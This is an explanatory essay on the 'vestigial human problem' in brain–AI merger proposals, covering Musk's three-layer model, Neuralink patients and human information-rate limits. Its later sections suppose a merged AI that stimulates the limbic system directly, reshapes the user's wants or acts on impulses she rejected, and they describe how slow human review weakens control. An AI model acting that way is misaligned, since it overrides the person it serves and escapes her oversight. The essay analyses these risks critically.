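# The vestigial human problem in proposals to merge humans with AI

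## What merging with AI means and why the human part might become useless

The vestigial human problem is an objection to the idea that people should join their brains to artificial intelligence in order to keep up with it. A merger means a lasting connection between a brain and an AI, close enough for the two to work as one mind. The AI part can grow more capable every year, while the brain stays roughly as it is. After enough years the brain may have nothing left to contribute, and the merger would then have caused the replacement that its backers hoped to prevent.

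Those backers include some of the best-known people in technology. Elon Musk, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, said in an interview reported in Axios' *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines* that humans must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI, and predicted that digital intelligence would exceed biological intelligence "by a substantial margin". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, mused in 2017 that "a merge is probably our best-case scenario". At the TED conference in April 2026, the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix told his audience that they would resist brain chips for a while, as they had the smartphone, and then give in. Both remarks appear in a Politico article that the Center for Genetics and Society (2026) reposted. In September 2026, the futurist Ray Kurzweil was joining a start-up whose brain-computer system involves snorting nanoparticles,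 according to *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026).

### Reading from a brain and writing to it

A brain-computer interface, or BCI, is a device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or both. Brain cells signal to one another partly by brief electrical pulses, and electrodes can pick up that activity from the scalp, the surface of the brain, or inside the tissue. Electrodes closer to the cells pick up finer signals but require more surgery to place.

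The electrodes record patterns of voltages, which software must learn to interpret. In a typical set-up, the user imagines moving a hand to the left, then to the right, while a program called a decoder learns which pattern goes with which intention. Afterwards, the decoder uses those patterns to move a cursor. Benzinga's *Elon Musk's Neuralink 'Incredible Technology' Can Make Humans 'Superhuman,' Says AI Expert* describes Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, who is paralysed from the neck down and controls a computer with his thoughts through the company's implant.

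Writing sends signals into the nervous system. An electrode passes a small current, the cells around it fire, and the person hears or feels something, or a tremor subsides. A cochlear implant, for example, turns sound into pulses on the auditory nerve. For a merger, writing is harder than reading. A decoder needs only a reliable correlation, and the user can watch the cursor and correct it. To write a thought, an engineer would have to know which of the brain's tens of billions of cells carry that thought in that particular person, and nobody knows this. Existing devices produce sensations or reduce symptoms, but they do not convey a proof or a knowledge of French.

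If a device only reads brain signals, the AI's results still reach the person through the eyes and ears, as they do from a phone. Someone using a chatbot can read a reply, decide whether to believe it and close the window. In a full merger, the person would have less time to judge the AI's output, or none, and it might seem like something they already knew.

The writer Scott Alexander makes a similar distinction between using an interface and merging in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). With an interface, he writes, a person could think "add 7 + 5" and get the answer from a calculator in their head, which is not much better than having the calculator in their hand. Merging would mean rewiring every section of the brain, until it is unclear in what sense the brain is still theirs.

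The MIT Media Lab's Cyborg Psychology group describes a path from external tools through wearable devices to possible neural implants that brings human thought and AI computation closer together. The group notes that researchers cannot yet study in people how such implants would affect human agency, because the technology is too new and the ethical constraints are too strict, so it runs simulations on language models instead. Most claims about full mergers therefore rest on argument or on evidence from looser partnerships between people and machines.

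### What "vestigial" means

Biologists call a structure vestigial when it has lost most or all of the function it served in an ancestor. Examples include the kiwi's tiny wings and the muscles around the human ear, which in other mammals swivel the ear towards a sound. A vestigial part can still have some use. A whale's hip bones no longer carry legs, but they anchor muscles used in mating.

A vestige that does little harm can also last for millions of years, as the ear muscles have, because natural selection removes a structure only where animals without it leave more offspring. But an eye and the brain tissue behind it use a lot of energy, which is one of the explanations biologists give for the blindness of many fish in dark caves.

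By this comparison, the vestigial human problem has a mild form and a severe one. A brain that neither helps nor hinders a merged mind might stay attached indefinitely, like the ear muscles. A brain that slows down the rest of the system is more like the eyes of cave animals, and there will be pressure to get rid of it. The analogy is imperfect because natural selection has no preferences, while the brain's fate would depend on engineers, employers, lawmakers and the person whose brain it is, some of whom may want to keep it for reasons unrelated to efficiency.

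### The argument in steps

Set out as premises, the problem looks like this:

1. The AI part of a merged mind keeps improving, and the brain does not, or improves far more slowly.
2. Past some point the brain adds nothing to what the merged mind can do.
3. People bypass a part that adds nothing, or remove it, or keep it as an ornament.
4. So the merger ends, in everything but appearance, as AI alone.

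The claim that the AI part will outpace the brain is empirical, and the usual reply is that implants could improve the brain too. *How humans will achieve immortality by transcending biology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines Neuralink's staff receiving implants that make them smarter, so that they design better implants, which make them smarter still. But the gains in that story come from the device. If the hardware improves while the brain tissue stays the same, the brain's share of the whole shrinks. The post more or less accepts this, since it treats the half-biological cyborg as an intermediate stage on the way to humans becoming AI.

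The claim that the brain will eventually add nothing is also empirical, and it is stronger than it looks. It concerns the human's marginal contribution, which is the performance of the human and AI together minus the performance of the AI alone.

*marginal contribution = P(human + AI) − P(AI)*

The human contribution can be positive even when the AI is much better than the person. Suppose an AI answers 95 questions out of 100 correctly and a person answers 70. If the person knows three of the five answers that the AI gets wrong, and the pair can tell which three, they score 98 together and the human contribution is 3. If the AI correctly answers every question the person can, the contribution is zero. If the person corrects those three but also overrules the AI on ten questions it had right, the pair scores 88 and the contribution is minus 7. So the human part becomes useless only if the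 AI is right wherever the human is right, or if the pair is bad at knowing when to listen to the human. Whether either condition holds has to be checked for each task.

The brain could also make a positive contribution for an economic reason, since a weaker worker is still worth having when the stronger one's time is scarce. But this applies only as long as connecting the brain costs less than buying an equivalent amount of extra computing, and there is no obvious reason to expect that to last.

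The claim that people will drop a part that adds nothing combines the prediction that firms or users under competitive pressure will route decisions around a slow component with the value judgement that performance should decide what stays. People can have other reasons to keep something. They still walk in cities full of cars, and a woman might want her brain kept in the system simply because it is hers.

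Whether the outcome would be bad depends partly on what one values and partly on whether a person survives the gradual replacement of her parts, which philosophers dispute. Someone who regards the final AI as a continuation of herself can accept every step of the argument without being alarmed.

### Early statements of the problem

The idea predates any implant that could make it relevant. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) hoped that brains and computers would soon work together very closely, through displays and keyboards rather than surgery. His model was the fig tree, which cannot reproduce without the insect that pollinates it and is that insect's only source of food.

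Licklider based part of his case on a small study of himself. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to keep track of what he did during working hours, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. For example, he once had to compare six experiments that had each measured speech against noise in a different way. It took him several hours of calculation to make the figures comparable, and then a few seconds to see what they showed. He proposed that computers should do the calculation and leave people to interpret the results. One man's record of his own work is thin evidence, as he admitted, but it shows that he expected the human role to be choosing the question and recognising the answer.

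Licklider did not expect symbiosis between people and computers to last. He called it "probably not the ultimate paradigm" and was willing to concede the distant future of thinking to "machines alone". Before that, he expected "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. A study group working on Air Force problems had guessed that machines would be doing militarily significant thinking by themselves in 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He expected people to set the goals and supply the motivation "at least in the early years" of the partnership.

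Licklider also described systems that he did not count as symbiosis. Designers had tried to fully automate some large military and information systems and had fallen short, so the remaining operators did whatever had proved infeasible to automate. They were there "more to help than to be helped", and he suggested calling such systems "humanly extended machines". This is close to a description of the vestigial human, who can be recognised by a job that consists of whatever engineers have not yet automated.

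In 1960, Licklider argued that a large computer was too fast and too expensive to wait for one person to think, so he proposed that it serve many users in turn. An AI part joined to a single brain would also have to wait, and it could use that time only by doing work the brain took no part in.

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962, revised 1999), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke credited the physicist J. D. Bernal with suggesting, in a 1929 book, that mechanical substitutes might eventually replace everything in the human body except the brain. Clarke asked how long a partnership between flesh and machine could last. Would "the purely organic component become such a hindrance that it has to be discarded"? He thought it must, and that there was "nothing to regret, and certainly nothing to fear".

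Clarke's reasons were mostly about engineering. Nerve cells are slow and bulky, and he cited a calculation by the mathematician John von Neumann that electronic cells could be ten billion times more efficient. He also argued that the body spends most of its energy breaking down and rebuilding itself, and that flesh needs elaborate protection almost everywhere in the universe, while machines can tolerate the conditions and the travel time. These reasons support the severe form of the problem, in which the brain is a burden, more strongly than the claim that the brain adds nothing, because efficient components do not guarantee a capable mind. In a later postscript, Clarke conceded that a computer with the abilities of HAL, the machine in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, had proved far harder to build than enthusiasts had imagined.

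*Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) quotes a commentator who observed in 1961 that automation frees workers from routine and also frees the machinery from "man's limitations". Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline, who worked for the American space programme, had the opposite hope when they coined the word "cyborg" in 1960. They used it for a hybrid of organism and artefact that would leave a person in a spacecraft free "to explore, to create, to think, and to feel".

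### Alexander and Yampolskiy

Clarke expected a partnership that would decay, but in a 2024 essay Alexander doubts that it will even begin. He notes that surgeons could implant swords and guns in people's arms, but nobody wants them to. This argument is not very strong, since people readily accept pacemakers and cochlear implants when the body lacks something. His argument about timing is better. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, teams of grandmasters and programs could beat programs alone, but now the human adds nothing. Other kinds of thinking may go through a similar period, but true merging is so difficult that the period will probably have ended before anyone can do it. The eccentric rich people who merge anyway will end up "slightly less far behind the AIs than everyone else".

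That conclusion depends on whether humans stop having anything useful to contribute before merging becomes possible. Alexander gives a reason to think they will, but his evidence comes from a single game with fixed rules and an agreed goal.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, supplied the phrase now associated with the problem in a 2024 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, which Benzinga reported. He supported Neuralink's work for disabled people without reservation, but argued that a hybrid makes sense only while both the human and the machine contribute something. At first the combination might make a person superhuman. Later, if he was no longer smarter or more creative than the machine, "the system finds me as a biological bottleneck." A bottleneck is worse than a vestige because it slows down everything that has to pass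 through it, which corresponds to the minus 7 in the example above.

On Nate Hagens's podcast The Great Simplification in September 2026, Yampolskiy made the general case against building superintelligence without mentioning implants, but one of his answers also applies to mergers. Hagens asked whether AI could offer wisdom, and Yampolskiy replied that AI can learn to beat humans at it if someone can formalise wisdom and propose a way to measure it. If he is right, the AI part of a merged human will eventually match any human contribution precise enough to test, and the brain's only secure contributions are those that no performance test would detect.

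Yampolskiy's remedy is to stop the AI part from growing that far. He wants to ban general superintelligence permanently and have humans use narrow systems as tools instead, such as a model that only folds proteins. "Don't build a replacement for humanity," he said. The ban would prevent the argument's first premise from coming true. It would also remove most of the reason for merging, since Musk and Altman propose merging as a response to the machines Yampolskiy would forbid.

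### Five things a human part might contribute

The step-by-step argument is about how well the brain performs, but a person might bring more than performance to a merged mind. A person could contribute in five ways: capability, goals, control, understanding, and being the subject who lives the life. These roles overlap, and the list is a convenient way to sort the question rather than an established theory.

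The formula for marginal contribution measures the human's role in adding capability. For example, a translator adds capability by catching a joke that the software rendered literally.

A taxi passenger who names a street sets the goal, even if she cannot drive. Licklider gave people this role, and a brain could in principle keep it long after machines had surpassed it at every skill. To have control, the passenger must also be able to make the car stop, because a goal that nobody can enforce or revise is closer to a wish. Speed threatens control even when the machine is not especially clever. Clarke quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning that human criticism of a fast machine may have no effect until long after it is relevant. In his 2026 interview, Yampolskiy says that societies can restrain individuals because people are roughly equal in strength and intelligence, and that this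 equality would not extend to something vastly smarter.

Understanding an answer means grasping why it is right. A student who can explain each step of a proof and one who copied it without a mistake hand in identical homework, so measuring output alone won't reveal who understands it. The same difference could arise within a merged mind if the AI part produces conclusions that the biological part acts on but cannot explain.

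The last role for the human is to have the experiences. Even if a robot cooks dinner better than its owner, the owner is the one who tastes it. Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, argues that this gives humans a permanent advantage. He accepts that AI systems may come to surpass people on almost every measure, but says that only a creature with a central nervous system can feel pain, joy or love, and that a reliable ethics must be based on such feelings. He also argues that nobody can manufacture or simulate a nervous system, because it has to grow.

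Stewart asserts that last step more than he proves it, and history gives some reason to be wary. Hong found that writers in the 1960s, faced with machines that seemed to think, moved the essence of humanity from intelligence to emotion. Stewart makes the same move sixty years later, and further improvements in machines may force another. Even if he is right, the brain would be the only part of the merged mind that felt anything, and feeling would not make the brain any faster or more accurate. Anyone who judged the system by its results would still have the same reasons to leave the brain out of decisions.

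## Musk's three-layer proposal, in which humans supply the goals

Musk has proposed a three-layer model in which the emotional part of the brain would be the main source of goals. This part is the limbic system, a group of structures deep in the brain that play a part in emotion and appetite. The second layer is the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, which does the thinking. An AI far more intelligent than the cortex would form the third layer and work out how to satisfy the other two. The human part would not have to be intelligent to keep its role. Musk argues that the limbic system isn't intelligent either, yet the cortex already spends most of its effort trying to satisfy it.

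### From "bandwidth limited" to "source of will"

Musk's first complaint was that information passes too slowly between brains and computers. In a 2016 interview with Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, he said that people are "currently bandwidth limited". Musk Wiki's *Human–AI symbiosis*, which quotes the interview, reports that he already wanted to combine a fast connection to the cortex with wide access to AI.

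By 2018 Musk had added the limbic system to his proposal. He said in *Human Civilization and AI* (2018) that the cortex is "mostly in service to the limbic system", though people may think their reasoning is in charge. He told Axios that phones, computers and watches already form a "tertiary layer" on top of human thought. He said Neuralink's long-term aim was a symbiosis with AI that would keep governments and large corporations from monopolizing intelligence.

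Musk described all three layers in a 2019 interview with Lex Fridman. He said the human brain is like "a monkey brain with a computer stuck on it". The monkey part, the limbic system, doesn't understand what the computer, the cortex, is doing. When it is hungry, tired or angry, it passes the impulse to the cortex, which acts on it. Musk thinks the dumb part controls the smart part, contrary to what one would expect. As evidence, he cited the enormous amount of thought people put into having sex without having children, which he could explain only as an effort to please the limbic system. He reasoned that if these two layers can coexist, perhaps people can coexist just as peacefully with an added digital superintelligence. He expected most of a merged person's intelligence to be digital, and said only that the chance of success was "above zero percent".

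When the two men talked again in 2024, Fridman asked what use a superintelligent species would have for humans. Musk answered that there was some argument for humans as a "source of will" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*). The limbic system would want something, the cortex would plan how to get it, and the wish would pass on to the computers. In a benign scenario, the AI might be "simply trying to make the human limbic system happy". He thought dating apps already worked this way, using gigawatts of computing to help people find sex. He said the merger might help with AI safety but that he would not claim it was a panacea.

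In 2019 Musk had also said of superintelligent machines that "if you cannot beat them, join them", which sounds like a plan for keeping up with them. But a human who only supplies the goals does not keep up, just as a taxi passenger can name a street without being able to drive. Showing that the human's marginal contribution is zero would therefore not refute this version of the proposal.

The proposal does not explain why anyone would keep the human layers. In 2019 Musk said he had never met a person who wanted to delete either the limbic system or the cortex, but in his scheme everyone he has met consists of those two layers. The company that runs the AI layer, or an employer who pays for its output, might not want to keep them. Musk himself teaches his engineers to try deleting any part of a process before they improve it, and tells them that if they never have to put anything back, they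 have not deleted enough.

### Why Musk wants people to communicate faster

An AI can serve a person's wishes only if it can find out what they are. People can take in a screen at a glance, but they reply by speaking, typing or swiping, and Musk considers this slow output the main obstacle. Brown reports in *Elon Musk says Neuralink could bring A.I. 'superintelligence' to the brain* that Musk said in 2019 that human speech would resemble whale sounds to a computer. By 2024 he was comparing people to trees, saying that someone might sincerely want to make a plant happy, but the plant is "not saying a lot".

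Musk calculated that the average human output is below one bit per second, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody communicates 86,400 tokens in a day. He mixed up his units. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, while a token is the word or piece of a word that a language model handles as one unit, and it usually carries several bits. The mistake barely changes the result. A person who speaks and types 20,000 four-letter tokens in a day produces about 80,000 bits, using the common estimate of about one bit per letter of English. That is just under one bit per second.

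A bigger problem is that the average includes sleep and the hours in which the man had nothing to say. It measures how much he chose to communicate, and he might not have said more through a faster channel.

Neuralink's engineers want to carry more information between the brain and the computer by placing more electrodes in the brain. The 2019 design that Brown describes had 1,024 electrodes, each thinner than a blood cell, on a chip four millimetres square. The company planned to give its first patients four chips, three near the brain areas that control movement and one near the area that handles touch. All of these areas are in the cortex, so a patient's wishes would reach the computer only after the cortex had turned them into intended movements. This fits Musk's order of layers but gives the AI no direct connection to the limbic system.

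In the 2024 Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Musk thought an implant might reach a megabit per second in about five years. He thought human output could eventually rise by a factor of between a thousand and a million. Neuralink would start with medical uses, such as restoring communication to paralysed people and some sight to blind people. He also hoped to give the paralysed patients a faster output than anyone else has, saying, "Let's give people superpowers." Once thousands of patients had lived with implants for years at little risk, healthy people could have them too. He wanted robots to do the surgery, as they do laser eye surgery, partly because he wanted a large number of humans to determine the future.

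The claim that an AI would get bored with its slow human is the weakest part of the case. Whether a listener makes the effort to understand depends on what the listener cares about. A newborn baby communicates almost nothing, slowly and ambiguously, yet its parents get up at three in the morning to work out what it wants, while people often ignore fast and eloquent speakers. Musk's own example of a phone supports this. He notes that an eternity passes between two keystrokes from a computer's standpoint, but the phone still waits for the next one.

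### What neuroscientists make of the layers

Musk's model resembles the neuroscientist Paul MacLean's theory that the brain has three parts, each from a different stage of evolution. According to Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain*, MacLean believed that each part was a semi-independent brain with its own intelligence, memory and sense of time. Anatomy does not support this theory. For example, the earliest jawed fish already had basal ganglia, which MacLean had assigned to the reptilian part. Musk's model has only two biological layers, but he too describes the limbic system as primitive, something that "even reptiles have".

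Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020), in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, asked psychologists to give up this picture. They reject the ideas that evolution added newer brain structures on top of older ones and that these additions gave animals complex new abilities. Neurobiologists discredited both ideas long ago, they write, but psychology textbooks still teach them. Freethought Blogs' *Psychologists don't really believe that, do they?* (2020) reproduces one of their examples, a leading textbook that describes a shark's brain as "not-so-complex" and mainly there to regulate survival. Biologists prefer the account that vertebrates share the same basic brain regions, which each lineage enlarged and rewired in its own way.

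This removes the precedent on which Musk based his optimism. The cortex and the limbic system evolved together, and animals in which they worked badly together tended to leave fewer offspring. If the cortex had instead been added to a finished limbic system and had still served it, an even more intelligent AI might do the same. But nobody has ever attached a ready-made intelligence to a brain and observed which one ended up in control.

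Not all human wants come from below the cortex. Fridman objected in 2024 that people also want power and want to relieve suffering. Musk thought the desire for power was limbic too, but he granted that some goals are "fairly cerebral" and gave his own wish to understand the universe as an example. This concession matters because if the cortex can produce goals that didn't come from the limbic system, an AI layer might produce goals that came from neither.

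A narrower version of Musk's claim, that a fairly simple signal can train a much more complicated system, has much better support. Cells in the midbrain, well below the cortex, release dopamine. The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz recorded from these cells in monkeys and found that they fire in a burst when a reward is better than expected and fall quiet when an expected reward fails to arrive. The dopamine strengthens or weakens connections between other brain cells, which makes the animal more likely to repeat whatever led to the better reward. Much of it goes to the striatum, a region beneath the cortex that helps select actions, and some goes to the frontal cortex. The cortex also sends signals back to the dopamine cells and affects which events they respond to as surprising, so neither simply controls the other.

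Losing this kind of guidance can be disastrous. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who has reluctantly suggested a merger of his own, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about a case he had read about. A man whose brain damage had removed his emotions could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made terrible financial decisions. He sounds like the best-known patient of this kind, whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio studied and whose damage was in the frontal cortex. The story supports Musk's view that intelligence needs guidance about what matters, but counts against his view of where in the brain that guidance comes from.

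### How a simple part could steer a clever one

In the same interview, Patel made the best case for the analogy. Emotions that evolved millions of years ago, in a very different environment, still guide what people do. He wondered whether this might be an example of successful alignment, AI researchers' term for getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intended. The brainstem, at the base of the brain, might in effect produce a drive to mate with someone successful, without specifying whether success means owning cattle or having a law degree. The cortex determines what counts as success and guides behavior toward it.

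Sutskever replied that nobody knows how this works. He could imagine how genes might build a desire for good-smelling food, since they would only have to connect smell-detecting cells to dopamine-releasing ones. But people also care about their social standing, which no sensor detects, so the brain has to work it out from a great deal of information. Sutskever had considered whether genes mark a spot in the cortex and make people care about whatever is active there, but he rejected the idea because some children have half of their brain surgically removed, and the usual regions then appear in the remaining half. Engineers who want a less intelligent human layer to steer a more intelligent artificial one therefore have an example, but they cannot yet copy it.

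For Musk's analogy to hold in a merged mind, the person's signals would have to shape what the AI pursues. In the brain, dopamine physically changes the cells that do the planning, whereas a model's settings are changed during training by its developers, who choose the data and goals. If an implant sent a woman's wishes to a finished model, the model would receive them as instructions, like a typed message, and act on them only as far as its training allowed. For her limbic system to play the role Musk describes, the developers would have to let her signals keep retraining the model. Musk also speaks of aligning AI with "collective human will", but a cortex serves only one limbic system, so it is unclear from the analogy how to combine a billion of them.

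The cortex also has a reason to cooperate that an AI would lack. The brainstem keeps the heart and lungs working, and the cortex dies along with the brainstem if they stop. An AI in a data centre would keep running after its user died.

The AI would also have to interpret the signal as the person would wish. The limbic system's record on this is mixed. Sexual desire evolved because it led to offspring, but people have used their cortex to invent ways to satisfy the desire without having offspring. Patel's successful alignment succeeds only in satisfying the craving. Hunger has a similar history, and Sutskever mentioned it as a feeling that misleads people where food is abundant. Suppose a man on a diet passes a bakery, and his implant picks up a strong desire for cake. An AI that tried to make his limbic system happy would order one. To serve him, the AI would have to know about the diet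 and rank it above the craving, as he sometimes does himself. Musk regards this kind of overruling as good practice, and described his rule about deleting parts as "a cortical override to a limbic instinct".

Finally, the AI would have to leave the person's wants largely unchanged, because a system that changes a want to satisfy it is no longer serving the person who had it. The best reason to doubt that this would happen is Musk's own prediction that AI is "obviously gonna one-shot the human limbic system", reported in Briefly's *Elon Musk Warns That AI Is "Obviously Gonna One-Shot the Human Limbic System"*, which summarises an article in Futurism. In video games, to one-shot an enemy is to kill it with a single blow. The article connects his remark with the adults and minors who already form deep romantic attachments to chatbots, including Musk's own Grok.

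Musk also predicted that AI would raise birth rates, and that its makers would program it to do so. Many people might welcome more births, but if a company programs an AI to make people want children, that desire comes partly from the company, and the limbic system is only where it takes effect.

An implant that also writes to the brain would make such changes easier. In 2024 Musk described Neuralink's device as a general means of reading and generating electrical signals, and he thought everything a person has ever felt consists of such signals. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to receive a small current through electrodes deep in their brains. An AI tasked with making a limbic system happy, and wired into it, could stimulate it directly, which would be much quicker than finding out what the person hoped to do with her life.

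### What ten bits per second can do

Musk assumes that people think faster than they can speak or type. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected evidence that thinking is slow too. They estimated how many bits per second people handle in different tasks, counting only the differences that affect the result. In typing, for example, hitting a key slightly harder doesn't count because it leaves the text unchanged. An expert typist makes about ten keystrokes a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. At that rate, Meister explains in The Transmitter, the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

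Blindfolded speedcubing is a good test of whether slow fingers explain people's low information rates. Players study a scrambled Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. In one record attempt, the player looked at the cube for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at nearly 12 bits per second, before he had to make any turns. Players tend to divide their time about equally between looking and turning, which would be odd if their hands were much slower than their minds. In other tasks, rates ranged from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to about 50 for recognising objects.

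Scientific American reports that the researchers call the feeling of a boundless inner stream of thought "the Musk illusion". Outside experts mostly accept the figures for deliberate tasks. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei calls them "airtight" in Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), but adds that the rate could be much higher if unconscious processes such as walking were included. Even *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a piece by Angle on the website of the implant maker Paradromics, describes perception and behaviour as consistently below 50 bits per second.

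At 10 bits per second, someone who is awake for 16 hours produces at most:

*10 bits per second × 57,600 seconds = 576,000 bits, or 72 kilobytes*

That is less data than most of the photographs on her phone contain. An implant that ran at Musk's megabit per second could send the whole day's worth in just over half a second, and would then have nothing to send until she thought of something else.

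But a person can choose among many options with only a few bits. Zheng and Meister illustrate this with the game Twenty Questions. Each well-chosen question halves the remaining possibilities, so twenty answers can pick out one item from 2^20, or about a million. At 10 bits per second, that takes two seconds. Suppose a retired teacher asks an AI what to do with her savings, and it draws up a million plans. It asks whether she wants to leave money to her grandchildren, then whether she could stand to lose a tenth of it in a bad year, and so on. Twenty answers are enough to settle on one plan. In principle she could make 28,800 choices like this in a 16-hour day, so her slow output does not prevent her from setting the goal.

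Musk made a related point in 2024, saying that an internet meme conveys a lot to people who already know the template because the sender only has to add the new part. He also saw some value in a slow channel because it forces people to work out what matters most, and he expected a faster one to make them more verbose.

The teacher's difficulty is that she did not write the list and never sees what else was on it or what the AI left off. If each plan were a page of 3,000 letters, she could read one in about one to two minutes at the reading rates Zheng and Meister give, but reading all of them would take two to four years without sleep. Faster output would not help her, because the slow part is understanding the choices.

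She would also struggle to supervise the AI. If it made a million decisions a day on her behalf, she could review at most 28,800 of them, or about 3 per cent, by spending two seconds on each for 16 hours. Bandwidth therefore limits how closely people can control an AI much more than it limits their ability to give it a purpose. An implant a thousand times faster would relax that limit only if she could also decide a thousand times faster.

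Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, doubts that she could. He separates how much data an implant can record, how much of this data can be interpreted by software, and how much of the result the user can confirm as something she meant. Extra electrodes directly increase the raw recording, but each addition increases the confirmed output by less. The first gains can be large because intentions are buried in noisy activity across many cells. A paralysed person may need a very rich recording just to produce tens of bits per second. After that, the limit is how fast the user can form and choose goals.

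Jiang also gives an evolutionary reason. Mammal brains have grown several thousandfold in volume, yet the timing of their electrical rhythms has stayed much the same, possibly because the rhythms have to match the speed of muscles. That explanation is speculative, and Jiang's article argues from other people's research. He accepts that a faster inner stream of plans might exist, since all the existing measurements come from people using their ordinary bodies.

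### Bostrom's objection to implants

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom questioned whether healthy people would need a brain implant. Surgery carries risks such as infection and bleeding, and people can get most of the same benefits from devices outside the skull, such as a screen for reading information from the internet. The eye already sends millions of bits per second to the brain, and a large part of the cortex specialises in making sense of them. Bostrom thought that sending data faster would do little good unless the brain could also understand it faster.

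Musk could reply that Bostrom is mostly talking about input, while his own complaint is about output. The distinction is fair, but Zheng and Meister's estimates extend the objection to output. Someone who speaks comfortable English conveys about 13 bits per second, already close to the pace at which people seem to form deliberate choices. Jiang reports that Zheng and Meister joked that typing through a very advanced Neuralink might eventually be as fast as making a phone call. That would transform the life of someone who cannot move or speak, and whom no external keyboard could help, but it is a poor reason for brain surgery for someone who can pick up the phone.

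An implant does have one advantage over a phone, which is that it can read signals the user never chose to send. Jiang lists fatigue, emotion, shifts of attention, the brain's reactions to errors, and actions that a person has prepared but not yet taken. An AI could use these signals to learn a good deal about what someone wants, without waiting for her to put it into words. This is probably the best answer to Bostrom, and it would also let the AI get past the limit of 10 bits per second.

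It would do so by skipping the step in which the person decides what she wants. Jiang points out that the brain may activate a word as only one of several candidates, or prepare an action and then cancel it. Software may also detect a preference before the person is willing to express it. He argues that such a signal counts as communication only once the user has recognised and approved it, and she still approves signals at the old, slow rate. If the AI acts without her approval, it has to decide which of her impulses reflect what she wants. It might, for example, send her sister a furious reply that she had composed in her head and then decided against.

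## Brain implants assisted by AI, and what changes when the user is removed

Today's implants are much simpler than the one Musk hopes for, but AI has begun to take over some of the work of using them, such as guessing which target a user is aiming at or drafting a sentence he might want to say. This lets researchers check, on a small scale, how much of the result still depends on the user.

### What people do with implants now

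Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, was paralysed in an accident at a lake in 2016. For years afterwards he used a computer by tapping the screen with a stick held in his mouth. "I just draw in resources," he says in Vance's *The Merge*, "and give nothing out." On 28 January 2024 a surgeon removed a circle of bone from his skull, and a robot sewed threads lined with electrodes into his motor cortex, the area that plans voluntary movements. He now moves the cursor by thinking about where he wants it to go.

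Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain", which overstates what the implant does. It only reads brain signals, and the software that works out where he wants the cursor contains no chess program, so when he wins a game of chess, he has chosen the moves himself.

Neuralink had put implants in three people by the end of 2024 and in 21 by late January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). Seven of them had surgery in London in the last three months of 2025, according to NIHR UCLH BRC's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. In November 2026 the company put the total at more than 30 and announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had let it launch LINK, which it calls the country's first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface. A pivotal trial is the late-stage study on which a company usually bases its application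 to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control muscles, may be eligible, but the announcement did not give the number of participants or the trial's length. Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026) points out that permission to run a trial is not approval of the implant, which remains experimental.

All recipients of Neuralink's implant so far have severe medical conditions. The company hopes to put the device in a healthy person by 2030, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Neuralink Plans Speech Trial, Nonmedical Brain Implant* (2025).

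The results Neuralink has chosen to publish suggest that its best users now control a cursor about as well as people using a mouse by hand. Someone with working hands conveys 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse. Several participants have reached that range, and one passed 10 in his first week. This is also roughly the rate that Zheng and Meister estimated for most kinds of deliberate behaviour, so there may be little room for improvement. In the published results, other participants typed up to 40 words a minute by matching letters to imagined movements of ten fingers.

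### Letting an AI write the sentence

Bradford Smith was the first Neuralink participant with ALS. He can't speak, and he types by moving a cursor with his brain signals, so slowly that a conversation can move on before he finishes. In 2025 he began using Musk's chatbot Grok to draft messages. This Life Mag's *An AI Copilot Quadrupled the Performance of This Wearable Brain-Reading Device* (2025) mentions the arrangement, which MIT Technology Review had reported earlier that year. Grok offers several replies and Smith picks one. When a friend wanted gift ideas for a girlfriend who loved horses, Smith chose Grok's suggestion of a bouquet of carrots. A synthetic copy of his old voice can read the chosen reply aloud.

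Grok came up with the joke, and Smith recognised that it was funny and that he was willing to have said it. Suppose the program offers him three replies of about 100 letters each. At the common estimate of one bit per letter, each reply carries about 100 bits, while choosing among three supplies log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. By this rough measure, he contributes less than 2 per cent of the information in the reply. He can also reject all three and write the whole reply himself, but his friend has to wait while he types.

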